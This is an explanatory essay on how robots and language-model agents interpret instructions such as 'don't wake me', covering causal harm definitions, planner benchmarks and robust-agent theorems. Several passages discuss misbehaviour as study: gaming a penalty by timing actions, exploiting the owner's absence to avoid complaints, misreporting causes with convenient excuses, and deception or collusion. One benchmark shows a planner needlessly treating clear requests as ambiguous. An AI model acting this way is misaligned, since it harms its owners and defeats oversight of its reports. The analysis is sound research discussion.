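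*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that separates the two situations. An agent intends an outcome if another action, guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, would serve its objective just as well. If staying on the charger were guaranteed to wake the owner, the robot whose objective is an empty bed could stay there, so it intends the waking. The robot whose objective is a clean landing would still have to vacuum, so the waking is only a side effect.

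Farquhar and colleagues recognise this limitation. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its other behaviour is unlikely to do damage, a condition they call stability. In their simulation of a recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, but tastes changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Sleep is similarly unstable, because ordinary housework can wake the sleeper. Designers also need further assumptions or a simulation to measure these path-specific effects, because experiments alone can measure only those that occur within a single step.

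### Waking someone at 6:59

The but-for penalty relies on the dependence view of causation, which lawyers apply as the "but-for" test. The test fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect if the first had not. In a standard example discussed in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so it would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet Suzy clearly broke it.

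Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were while we change the suspected cause. For the 6:59 case, let V mean that the robot vacuums at 6:59, C that the alarm is set for 7:00, X that the vacuum cleaner wakes the owner, and Y that the alarm wakes the owner. W now means that the owner wakes by 7:00 from either cause.

X = V

Y = C and not X

W = X or Y

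On the actual morning, V, C, X and W are 1, and Y is 0 because the owner was already awake when the alarm rang. If we set V to 0 and recompute everything, X becomes 0, Y becomes 1 and W stays 1, so the vacuuming fails the but-for test. But the alarm did not actually wake anybody, so we may hold Y at 0. Setting V to 0 then makes W 0, so the vacuuming was an actual cause. The alarm was not an actual cause, because the owner still wakes if we set C to 0, even when we hold other variables at their actual values.

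This works only because the model records which noise woke the owner. With V, C and W alone, the vacuum cleaner and the alarm would have the same role, so the definition could not be used to distinguish them. The model could instead record the time. If W meant "awake at 6:59" rather than "awake by 7:00", the robot would count as a cause even under the but-for test.

If the vacuuming and the alarm woke the owner together at exactly 7:00, Halpern's definition would treat them as one joint cause, with each only a part of it. A robot that lost points only for whole causes could therefore avoid the penalty by timing its vacuuming to coincide with the alarm. Under two earlier versions of the definition, each would have been a cause on its own. Halpern does not claim to have proved any version right. He knows of no convincing way to do so, and thinks the best test of a definition is whether it is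 useful.

Beckers and colleagues note that omissions can also be actual causes, so a robot that could have switched off the alarm clock but didn't is in the same position as the one that let the dog bark. The actual-cause penalty passes the alarm test only if it counts the robot's actions and ignores what the robot let happen.

More recent papers have tried to make the definition easier to use. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) defines actual causes for sequences of actions in a logical language for describing change, and suggests that this could help with robot programming. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends Halpern's definition beyond causal models of the kind above. Neither change would stop the robot from losing points for saving its owner's life in a fire, because its shouting does cause the owner to wake.

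### When is someone worse off?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Their measure compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If U is how good the outcome is for the person, then

harm = average of max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)

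where the average covers everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum ensures that cases in which the person benefits do not cancel cases in which they suffer. The agent then maximises U − λ × harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm.

In the fire case, the default of doing nothing would have left the owner far worse off than being woken, so the harm is zero. In the light case, the owner loses sleep, so the harm is positive. At 6:59, the harm is the value the owner places on one more minute in bed and a gentler noise.

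Richens and colleagues explain why an objective should not depend only on outcomes. Suppose half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody. The any-waking penalty has the same weakness. If the owner wakes equally often with either of two robots, it penalizes them equally, even if one only blocks some of the street noise and the other blocks more of it but sometimes wakes the owner itself.

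They also show what can happen when an agent treats every bad outcome as its own fault. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, though the actual return could vary widely. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant built to avoid variation in the return never chooses the trade, and if its aversion is strong enough, it reduces or cancels the investment. One built to avoid causing harm never lowers Alice's expected return, because it does not count losses from market movements as harm it caused.

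Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. They counted a patient as harmed if the patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%, or halve the harm while reducing the benefit by only 0.2%. These figures are model estimates, not results from patients who received the lower doses, and they exclude any harm the symptom score does not capture.

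Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under fairly weak conditions, any such objective becomes needlessly harmful after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The harm is needless because another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and caused less harm. A particular household may never experience such a change, but the result does mean that adjusting the points for each awakening cannot make the any-waking penalty safe everywhere.

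### Objections to the harm penalty

Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, because it compares the treatment with itself. Likewise, if a vacuuming robot's default were its usual 5:00 schedule, it could wake its owner every day and the formula would still give zero harm.

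They use a default level of wellbeing instead. An action harms somebody if it causes an outcome below that level in place of a better one. The harm is "strict" only if the alternative would not have turned out worse. They illustrate the distinction with a self-driving car that steers its passenger, Bob, into a safety fence to avoid a more serious collision.

The fire case has the same structure. Let undisturbed sleep have a value of 1, being woken 0.5 and being caught in the fire 0, and let the default be 1. If we hold fixed that the fire did not reach the owner, silence would have let them sleep, so the shouting harmed them. Without that assumption, silence would have left them in the fire, so the harm was not strict. A robot that loses points only for strict harm can therefore shout.

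The answer still depends on which alternatives the model includes. Bob complains that the car should have warned him, because he could have steered around the obstacle himself. If the robot could have put out the fire quietly, its owner could make a similar complaint, and the shouting would then count as strict harm.

Whether an act harms someone also depends on the default level. Batman does not harm his friend Robin by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, but Beckers and colleagues think he might if Robin is his caddy and has received new clubs every year. Similarly, a robot that had closed the bedroom window every Monday before the bin lorry came might harm its owner by leaving it open one week, because an owner who had come to rely on this could reasonably expect undisturbed sleep.

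In an appendix to a longer version of *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues reply that this alternative counts some harmless actions as harmful. They argue that an action must cause a bad outcome to be harmful, but that causing one is not enough. They also note that strict harm is almost the same as their own measure, apart from the default level and the choice of alternatives. The choice between the two approaches may therefore matter less for the robot than the choice of default.

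*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) raises a more basic objection. A trial shows how often each outcome occurs under each treatment, but not what would have happened to the same person under the other one. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot vacuums, and the owner wakes on 50% of mornings when it does and 30% when it does not. On at least 20% of the mornings when it vacuums, the robot must then wake an owner who would otherwise have stayed asleep. The true figure could be as high as 50% if vacuuming also prevented every awakening that would have happened without it, perhaps by drowning out the lorry. If we assume that vacuuming never prevents an awakening, the figure is exactly 20%, but that assumption comes from a causal model rather than the trial data.

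The paper contrasts this with "interventionist harm", which compares how well a whole population does under each treatment and so avoids the problem. On that measure, however, the treatment that kills 20% of patients looks no worse than the one that kills nobody. A causal model can distinguish the two treatments, but the model may be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model. Under that definition, if noise from downstairs cannot reach the bedroom in the robot's model, the expected harm of using the blender is zero, however often it wakes the owner.

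### Where the numbers come from

The harm penalty does best in the four cases, but it is the only one that requires the robot to know what the owner prefers. Someone with an important exam may be glad that the vacuum cleaner woke them at 6:59, while someone who has slept badly may resent losing a minute of sleep. If the robot overestimates how much its owner likes sunrises, it could wake them at 5:00 to see one, for their own good, and the penalty would not prevent this.

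Penalties may not teach a robot to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained software agents partly on examples of what not to do. Some test tasks left it unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking.

The robot can instead include its uncertainty about the owner in the objective. Suppose some owners would set the penalty for an awakening at 20 points and others at 1 point. Quiet mode is worth using if the expected penalty is above 4.4 points, which is true when the robot assigns at least an 18% probability to its owner being in the first group. The objective determines this threshold, but the robot has to estimate the probability from what the owner says and does.

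## The view that large trained models already supply the context

A causal model of the house, a list of what owners might want and a penalty for waking somebody all contain knowledge that a programmer has to supply. On the fourth view, a large trained model can supply most of it instead. Developers train large language models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including complaints about neighbours who vacuum at six in the morning, advice on keeping a house quiet for a new baby, and novels in which somebody tiptoes past a sleeper. A model could hardly predict such passages well without learning that vacuum cleaners are loud, that noise wakes people and that most people resent being woken.

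The main attraction of this view is the models' breadth. The seven-variable model could not handle the blender until somebody added it, whereas ordinary writing already covers blenders, doorbells and squeaky stairs. It also covers exceptions that the owner never listed, such as waking somebody because of a fire.

People also infer a lot from the scene without noticing. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for a cup. A speaker pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink probably wants the dirty cup from the living room, while a speaker at the bathroom sink usually wants a clean one. A model trained on human writing might infer this without a rule about rubber gloves, which few programmers would think to write.

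### From an instruction to a plan

A language model only produces text, so a robot needs a program that turns the text into actions. One well-known design is SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, explain, it breaks an instruction into small steps and checks whether the robot can carry out each one. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "open the fridge", and the program chooses among them in three stages:

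1. The language model scores each skill by how likely it is as the next step in following the instruction.
2. A second model, trained on data about how robots interact with their surroundings, estimates the chance that the robot would succeed at that skill now.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers, carries out the skill with the highest product and starts again.

Suppose the owner says at bedtime, "Clear up the crumbs on the landing, but don't wake me." The table shows the calculation with made-up scores.

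| Possible next step | Score from the language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum in normal mode | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Vacuum in quiet mode | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Sweep with a brush | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The robot vacuums in quiet mode. The chance of success doesn't help it choose between the two modes, because the motor starts as reliably in either. The sleeper affects the decision only through the language model's score, so if that score doesn't account for the sleeper, nothing else in the program will correct it.

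Other planners rely less on the language model. In LLM+P, the model translates the instruction into a formal planning language, and a conventional program then searches for a sequence of actions. The search requires a hand-written file stating what must be true before each action and what the action changes, which amounts to a small causal model of the household.

### From images and words to movement

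A vision-language-action model does not use the list of skills, but turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, LLARVA. An image encoder converts the camera image into tokens, the same kind of numerical unit that language models use for pieces of words. A written prompt adds the type of robot, the task and the recent positions of the robot's joints. The model then predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. In the paper's tests, each action was eight numbers, seven for the speeds of the joints and one for opening or closing the gripper. The model also predicts the path the robot's hand will take across the image.

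Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope its general knowledge will carry over to movement. Gradient Flow's *Robotics Is Becoming AI's Ultimate Testing Ground* gives the sample command "put the Japanese fish delicacy in the lunch-box". A robot could follow it even if the phrase "Japanese fish delicacy" never appeared in the recordings, provided the original model connects the phrase with sushi.

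Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind announced on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), combines the two approaches. One model talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks progress. A second model turns each step into movement and can control a whole humanoid robot. If the owner complained about being woken, the first model would have to interpret the complaint, and the second might only have to press the quiet button.

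The announcement says little about how well the planner handles vague instructions and gives no success rates for them. Its sample command, to put the watering can "into the green bin in the bottom shelf", names both the object and its destination. Parada also introduces a safety test that measures, among other things, whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible.

Other models of this kind include NVIDIA's GR00T N1, Figure's Helix and Physical Intelligence's π0 series, which Lee (2026) highlights in an overview for LG's AI research division. According to Lee, Helix handles a variety of household objects on spoken or written instructions, while the π0 series is increasingly aimed at reducing failures that recur in real use.

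*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), an independent assessment, suggests that these robots often have difficulty doing household work even when they have interpreted the instruction correctly. It examined six household tasks, and robots had shown reasonable reliability and the ability to work in unfamiliar homes only for laundry folding and tidying. Rivière and Denain expect general language and vision models to play a growing part in working out what needs doing and where objects belong, and they note that Figure already uses OpenAI's models for this.

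### Working out which object is meant

People often refer to things as "it" or "the heavy one" and rely on the listener to remember what they were talking about. Jiang and colleagues built 2,700 test problems to see how robot planners handle this. Each problem contains a conversation followed by an instruction, which the planner has to carry out in a simulated home. In one conversation, a person talks about baking a potato and then asks the robot to put "a heated one" in the sink, but the planner fetches a plate.

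The problems come in three versions. The first names every object. The second uses vague expressions in the instruction but names the objects earlier in the conversation. The third replaces all the names except the first. Jiang and colleagues tested the planners on 1,000 tasks. The table shows how often three small language models completed the task when the conversation contained all the relevant information.

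| Language model | Objects named | Vague instruction | Vague almost throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 46.9% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) | 27.0% | 19.8% | 14.7% |

Most of the additional failures came from missing the right object. GPT-4o-mini missed it in 7.1% of tasks when the conversation named every object and in 46.2% when almost everything was vague. Failures to complete a plan for the right object became rarer, partly because the model identified the right object in fewer tasks and so had fewer chances to fail in this way.

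When a person prompted the model to think about what "the heated one" meant, it correctly identified the potato. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models can understand such expressions but fail to use this ability while planning. They therefore have the model rewrite the instruction in clear language before planning. With Llama 3.1, this raised the success rate on the vaguest problems from 22.1% to 29.3%.

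The remedy helped even more when the instruction was already clear, raising success from 46.9% to 59.0%. The same planner reached 57.7% on clear instructions without any conversation, so much of the benefit seems to come from removing irrelevant talk rather than from interpreting vague words. The planner still needed the conversation, however, because without it success on the vaguest problems fell to 9.4%.

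LLM+P, which uses a hand-written file of actions, usually did worse than SayCan on these problems. Jiang and colleagues think its strict format makes it hard to express the language model's knowledge. This result only weakly supports the view that trained models can replace hand-written knowledge, because all the planners struggled.

The experiment provides little evidence about the strongest current models. Jiang and colleagues focused on small ones because robots have limited onboard computing power. They also built the collection from simple tasks that one Llama-based planner had completed when the instructions were clear, and the planners worked from text rather than camera images.

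In 2024, Min and colleagues tested a different kind of vagueness, in which the meaning of an instruction depends on where somebody is going. Their simulated robot first explores a house. A person then says something like "Bring me a cup. I will be organizing my bed" and walks off. If the house has several bedrooms, the robot should watch where the person goes. In other tasks, the person has moved the object and gives only a hint about where it is now.

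The score for each successful task is the length of a reference path divided by the length of the path the robot took, capped at 1. A failed task scores zero. The table shows average scores, as percentages, in houses that were new to the robot. To isolate the planning, Min and colleagues gave the robot perfect recognition and handling of objects.

| Planner | Nothing relevant moves | The object has moved | The person is moving |
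|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner (GPT-4o) | 81 | 52 | 38 |
| Prompter (GPT-3.5) | 56 | 32 | 25 |

The GPT-4o planner did worst when the person's destination was clear. In a separate set of tasks with a moving person, it succeeded in 75% of the ambiguous cases but only 15% of the clear ones. It kept treating the evidence as insufficient and following the person, even when only one room fitted what they had said. Min and colleagues counted a clear task as a failure if the robot followed for more than 50 time steps, because such a robot would be less useful.

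These results are outdated as a measure of what language models can do, but they still show that a planner can fail by seeing ambiguity where there is none. The tests also used instructions built from templates, and the robot only delivered objects, so it could not do anything the person would mind.

### Supplying what nobody mentioned

*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the vacuum example, because its simulated people describe a situation and leave the robot to work out the task. In one case, a grandmother says that rain is coming into her office and that her grandson will call soon, and she asks for her cup and the small table. The robot should close the window, wipe the table and wash the cup before putting it down, although she mentions none of these jobs.

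The researchers wrote 400 such requests and gave each one a hidden list of conditions that the finished work had to meet. For 135 requests, the order of the work also mattered. The robot receives the request and a complete description of the house, including everything irrelevant to the request. In one of the two simulators, this description and the instructions for the model total about 84,000 tokens.

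Li and colleagues compared two methods. In the direct method, the language model reads everything and writes out the actions. Their own method, TaskGround, divides the work:

1. The language model picks out the relevant objects from a short inventory.
2. It lists the conditions to achieve, in order.
3. Fixed rules add conditions that it may have missed, such as closing an appliance before starting it.
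4. An ordinary program turns the list into actions and adds routine steps, such as opening a freezer before reaching into it.

The table shows success rates in the simulator with the longer descriptions.

| Language model | Final conditions only: direct | Final conditions only: TaskGround | Order also matters: direct | Order also matters: TaskGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 37.0% |
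| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 73.5% | 26.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 63.0% | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 29.0% |

The direct method makes the models look worse at understanding people than they are. GPT-5 met 77.9% of the hidden conditions on the tasks where order did not matter, but a task failed if even one condition was missing. Some failures were unrelated to understanding the request. When a person asked for bread, GPT-4o wrote placeholders such as "bread_id" instead of the object's number, so the simulator could not run the plan. GPT-4.1 tried to grab the bread without opening the freezer.

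Another request shows a gap in understanding. A person plans to make a sandwich at the kitchen counter and "sip some water" at the dining table, and asks the robot to get the area ready. The person doesn't mention that the counter, table and cup all need to be clean. Using the direct method, GPT-4o wiped the surfaces but did not wash the cup. GPT-4.1 also left the cup dirty, but GPT-5 washed it.

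This is what we would expect under the view if newer models absorb more everyday knowledge. But it is only one example, which Li and colleagues chose to illustrate a type of failure. Greater knowledge is also not the only possible explanation, because they set GPT-5 to reason at medium effort before answering. GPT-4o might have identified the need for a clean cup when prompted, just as the smaller model in the earlier experiment identified the potato.

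TaskGround's success only partly supports the view. The language model still has to recognise what matters in the request, and with this method even a small model comes close to GPT-5 working directly. But the improvement came partly from knowledge that people had written down. Li and colleagues found that the fixed rules helped, and they describe links such as serving water requiring a clean cup. Advocates of explicit causal models could fairly claim part of the credit, since the rules and the final program both encode which things must happen before others can.

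Human reviewers also removed every request whose intent was ambiguous. The tests therefore measure whether a robot can find an unstated meaning when only one exists. The complaint about the vacuuming fitted four different rules, so a careful reviewer would probably have removed it.

### Requests that do not fit the scene

A robot that relies on what is normal in human writing might carry on when its owner is mistaken. Hsieh and colleagues tested this with requests involving objects that were not there. Some were plausible slips, such as telling a robot to close a safe when the only thing to close was a jar. Others were absurd, such as asking it to open "the top elephant" instead of a drawer.

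They trained a version of LLARVA, called Instruct-Verify-and-Act, on recordings that included such requests along with suitable replies. It should answer the request about the safe by saying that it sees no safe and asking whether the person means the jar. They compared it with ordinary LLARVA on nine simulated tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

Ordinary LLARVA detected no false requests. The new version detected all the plausible false requests and about 96% of the absurd ones, based on the average of the per-task figures (the paper's text gives 97.78%). Its success rate on normal requests was 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for ordinary LLARVA, a difference Hsieh and colleagues consider too small to be meaningful.

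The failure of ordinary LLARVA counts against the idea that general training already supplies the context. The model builds on components trained on large amounts of text and images, which surely contain enough information to tell an elephant from a drawer, but the robot needed special training to use this information. The specially trained version may also have learned mainly to recognise the kinds of mistake in its training data. The test used short commands and took place entirely in simulation.

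Checking whether an object exists would not be enough to detect a mistaken complaint. Suppose the robot spends all night on its charger, a noisy bin lorry wakes the owner, and the owner tells the robot, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot and the owner are both in the room, so the camera image doesn't contradict the complaint. The owner is wrong about what caused the waking, and the robot would have to check its memory of the night to find the mistake.

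### Finding an object and foreseeing an effect

The references in Pearl's complaint are easy to resolve, since "you" is the robot and "me" is the owner. A robot could therefore identify every object in every instruction correctly and still learn the wrong rule. The owner needs it to foresee that running a loud machine near someone who is asleep will wake them, and none of the four tests directly measures this ability.

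In one of Li and colleagues' requests, a person says they are going to bed and want the place calm and dark, with no screens left on. The robot passes if six devices (the lamps and lights, the television and the computer) are off at the end. A robot that turned them all off and then started the dishwasher beside the bedroom wall would also pass, because none of the conditions concerns noise.

This would be easy to change. Li and colleagues already fail a robot that reaches the right final state in the wrong order, so their scoring can consider what happens along the way. A designer could place a sleeping person in the simulated house, give every machine a volume and fail any plan that wakes the sleeper. The request should not mention noise, since people usually don't. Including empty houses would also help, because a robot could then not pass by staying on its charger.

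Language models might do well on such a test because the knowledge it requires is very common, and GPT-5's success with the cup suggests that newer models can supply unstated requirements. But high scores for fetching the right mug would not be enough to establish whether large trained models already supply the context that instructions leave out.

### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

Even a robot that understands its owner perfectly may not do what its owner wants. Suppose its designers rewarded it during training only for getting the floors as clean as possible by breakfast. It may correctly predict that vacuuming at five will wake the owner and lead to a justified complaint, but this knowledge gives it no reason to wait. It might use the knowledge to choose a morning when the owner is away and cannot complain to the manufacturer.

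The forum post *Natural language alignment* discusses this problem for AI systems in general and considers the proposal that people could guide a very capable AI with commands in ordinary language. It reports that conventional safety researchers usually ask how a command could contain enough information, especially if the AI might deceive people or collude with other systems. The post expresses the hope that the model's understanding of language will supply the rest. It adds that every approach has to get its information from somewhere, whether from new mathematical theorems or from studying the inside of existing models.

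The reply is convincing about how much information the owner must supply. If a robot already has the four rules and assigns them equal probability, its owner can identify the right one with two bits of information, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The owner doesn't have to explain what noise is or why people sleep. A short sentence can therefore be enough for a listener that already knows a great deal.

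Some critics remain uneasy about using English at all. People fill the gaps in a sentence so easily that they don't notice them, so a plan that sounds complete may have many gaps. Writing the plan as mathematics at least forces its author to find them. Defenders answer that a system with a good grasp of English would fill the gaps as people do. Part of understanding "Don't wake me" is knowing that it isn't a request for a sedative, so a robot that reached for one would have misunderstood the instruction.

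That answer deals with literal-minded robots but not with deception. A robot that means to mislead its owner already understands what its owner said, and longer or clearer instructions would not change its goal. Even when a robot does aim at what its owner wants, its estimate of those wishes will contain errors, and if it searches hard for the highest-scoring plan, it is likely to find plans that score well because of those errors.

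### Misreading an instruction or disregarding it

If the blender wakes the owner at five in the morning, any of four failures could be responsible, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The robot thought that the instruction covered only vacuuming | More knowledge about noise and about the owner |
| Lapse | The robot would have said that blenders wake people, but did not consider this while planning | Working out what the instruction requires before planning |
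| Failed execution | The robot meant to close the kitchen door first, but the handle slipped | Better control of its movements |
| Disregard | The robot expected the noise to wake the owner and went ahead for the sake of another aim | A different objective, or limits that the robot cannot override |

The planner that confused a potato with a plate gave the right answer when prompted, so its error was a lapse. Larger models and more training data should reduce misreadings and may reduce lapses. But they could make disregard harder to detect, because a robot that understands its owner better can also better predict what its owner will notice.

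Asking the robot afterwards may not tell us which failure occurred. If it says it didn't realise blenders were loud, this could be true, or it could be the excuse most likely to satisfy the owner. The designers could learn more by keeping the instruction and the house the same and changing only how much the robot gains from finishing the smoothie early. A robot that had misread the instruction would have no reason to treat the noise differently when the reward changed. If it runs the blender beside a sleeper only when the reward is high, it has probably understood the instruction and decided that something else matters more.

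## Does following such instructions require a causal model, and do language models have one?

A robot that runs a blender near someone sleeping may not know that the noise could wake them. Pearl would give the robot an explicit causal model, while those who rely on large trained models expect it to have learned the connection from human writing. Since 2024, several mathematical results have narrowed this disagreement by showing that an agent that acts well in enough different circumstances must have learned a causal model of them, however its developers trained it. These results don't establish whether language models act that well, and tests suggest that they sometimes lose track of an unusual premise.

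### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved the first of these results. It concerns regret, which is how far the expected score of an agent's choice falls below the best expected score it could have achieved. In the earlier example, normal vacuuming earned 10 points with a 0.5 chance of waking the owner, and quiet vacuuming earned 8 points with a 0.05 chance. If the robot loses 10 points for waking the owner, the expected scores are 5 and 7.5. If quiet mode is the best option available, a robot that vacuums normally has a regret of 2.5.

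Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's regret stays below a small limit, δ, after any of a large set of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and the model is exact if the agent always acts optimally. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret actions after such changes.

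The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent copes with every change that fixes or shifts a variable in its environment, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows what has changed. Coping with unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
- The best action depends on the environment. If one action were always best, the agent could choose it without learning anything.
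- The agent's action affects its score directly, without altering any of the environmental variables on which the score depends.

Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, except those so finely balanced that changing some variable never changes the expected score.

The fourth condition excludes Pearl's robot, because its vacuuming makes the noise that wakes the owner. Richens and Everitt adopted this condition to simplify the proof and expected the result to hold without it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) then proved a version for agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a factory robot that uses tools and transforms products.

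### How an agent's choices reveal what it knows

The proof relies on giving the agent a series of gambles. Suppose a robot can make coffee silently, so its choice doesn't affect whether the owner is awake. Making coffee is worth 1 point if the owner is awake and −1 if the owner is asleep, and making none is worth 0. A researcher knows these values but not what the robot has learned about noise.

The researcher sets up a lottery. With probability q, a lorry drives past the house. Otherwise, the owner takes a sleeping pill and is certain to be asleep. If p is the chance that the owner is awake after a lorry passes, then

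expected score of coffee = q × (p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

Making coffee is the better choice when q is above 1/(2p). If an optimal robot starts making coffee once q passes 0.625, p must be 0.8. We can therefore work out p from the point at which the robot switches actions, without the robot having to report it.

A similar lottery gives the chance that the owner is awake when the street is silent, say 0.1. The two figures differ, so noise affects waking, and the researcher can move on to the causes of noise. If the robot's choices imply that the owner is awake on 17% of ordinary mornings, they also imply that lorries come on 10% of them (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17). A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the same reasoning from the agent's side. To control its score reliably, the agent has to know how the score's immediate causes work, then how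 their causes work, and so on.

An imperfect robot reveals less. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch at any q between about 0.56 and 0.69, so p could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. The reconstructed model may leave out causal links too weak to detect within this margin.

### What the theorem implies for a robot in a new house

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot make random decisions to see what happens, so to judge these patients' risks well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

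A robot that moves to a flat with thinner walls should not run its machines at night to find out which ones wake the new owner. If it acts well there from the start, and would do so in every other variation of the home, its behaviour must encode how its machines make noise and how noise wakes people.

The robot need not contain anything like the equations for N and W. The information could be spread across a large neural network, or stored in an enormous table of what to do in each house. Pearl and Mackenzie argued that a table of answers would be too long to be practical. Richens and Everitt's result implies that a table that worked in every house would contain the same causal information as the equations.

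A robot that works in only one house needs to know much less. If its owner always sleeps until eight, it can follow the rule "never vacuum before eight" without knowing that vacuum cleaners are loud. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) contains a related theorem that competence at a limited range of tasks implies only a partial model of the world.

The theorem also takes the robot's aims as given, and the reconstructed model covers only what affects the robot's score. If that score depends only on clean floors, and a woken owner doesn't interfere, the robot could perform perfectly in every house without learning that noise wakes people. The theorem therefore supports Pearl's view only for a robot whose objective already includes the owner's sleep.

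### New goals and counterfactuals

A robot also has to handle new requests in a house it knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many goals in a single environment, each goal being a sequence of up to n steps. Let P be the probability that an action leads to a particular result, and let δ now be the largest proportion by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. The agent's choices then determine P with an error of at most

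√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If quiet mode works with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of up to 11 steps and at most 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models as long as the agents did well on average.

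Adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the bed creaks whenever the owner stirs. Either the creak disturbs the owner or the owner's movement makes the bed creak. The robot can predict the results of its own actions in this house without knowing which is true, but it needs to know to predict how well the owner will sleep in a bed that never creaks.

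These results assumed that the agent observes everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, which matters for a robot that cannot see through the bedroom door. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) deals with agents that are not told which environment they are in, so what they know about it must be in their memory of past events.

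*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to have low regret only on average, and its result is directly relevant to complaints. An agent that meets this standard on a suitable set of tasks must know roughly how likely each result of its actions is. This is knowledge of interventions, the second level of Pearl's ladder. But even exact knowledge of these probabilities is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

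The earlier coin-toss example shows why. The owner wakes on 50% of mornings when the robot vacuums and 30% of mornings when it does not. If vacuuming never prevents an awakening, it causes 40% of the awakenings on mornings when the robot vacuums. If it drowns out every lorry that would have woken the owner, it causes all of those awakenings. A robot could plan equally well without knowing which of these was true, but it could not tell whether its owner's complaint was likely to be justified.

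Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. Developers who want robots to understand reproaches would therefore have to include tasks in which the counterfactual makes a difference.

### How language models handle what-if questions

The theorems apply to agents that already perform well, so applying them to language models requires measuring how well those models perform. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) separates two skills needed to answer a counterfactual question: noticing that the premise has changed, and then working out what follows from the new premise. A model trained mostly on ordinary questions may answer the ordinary version of the question instead.

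Many tests supply the variables and rules, much like Pearl's mini-Turing test. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when nobody supplies them. They collected 220 questions from sources such as Quora and the *xkcd What If* site, on subjects including physics, engineering and history. A typical question might be what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular.

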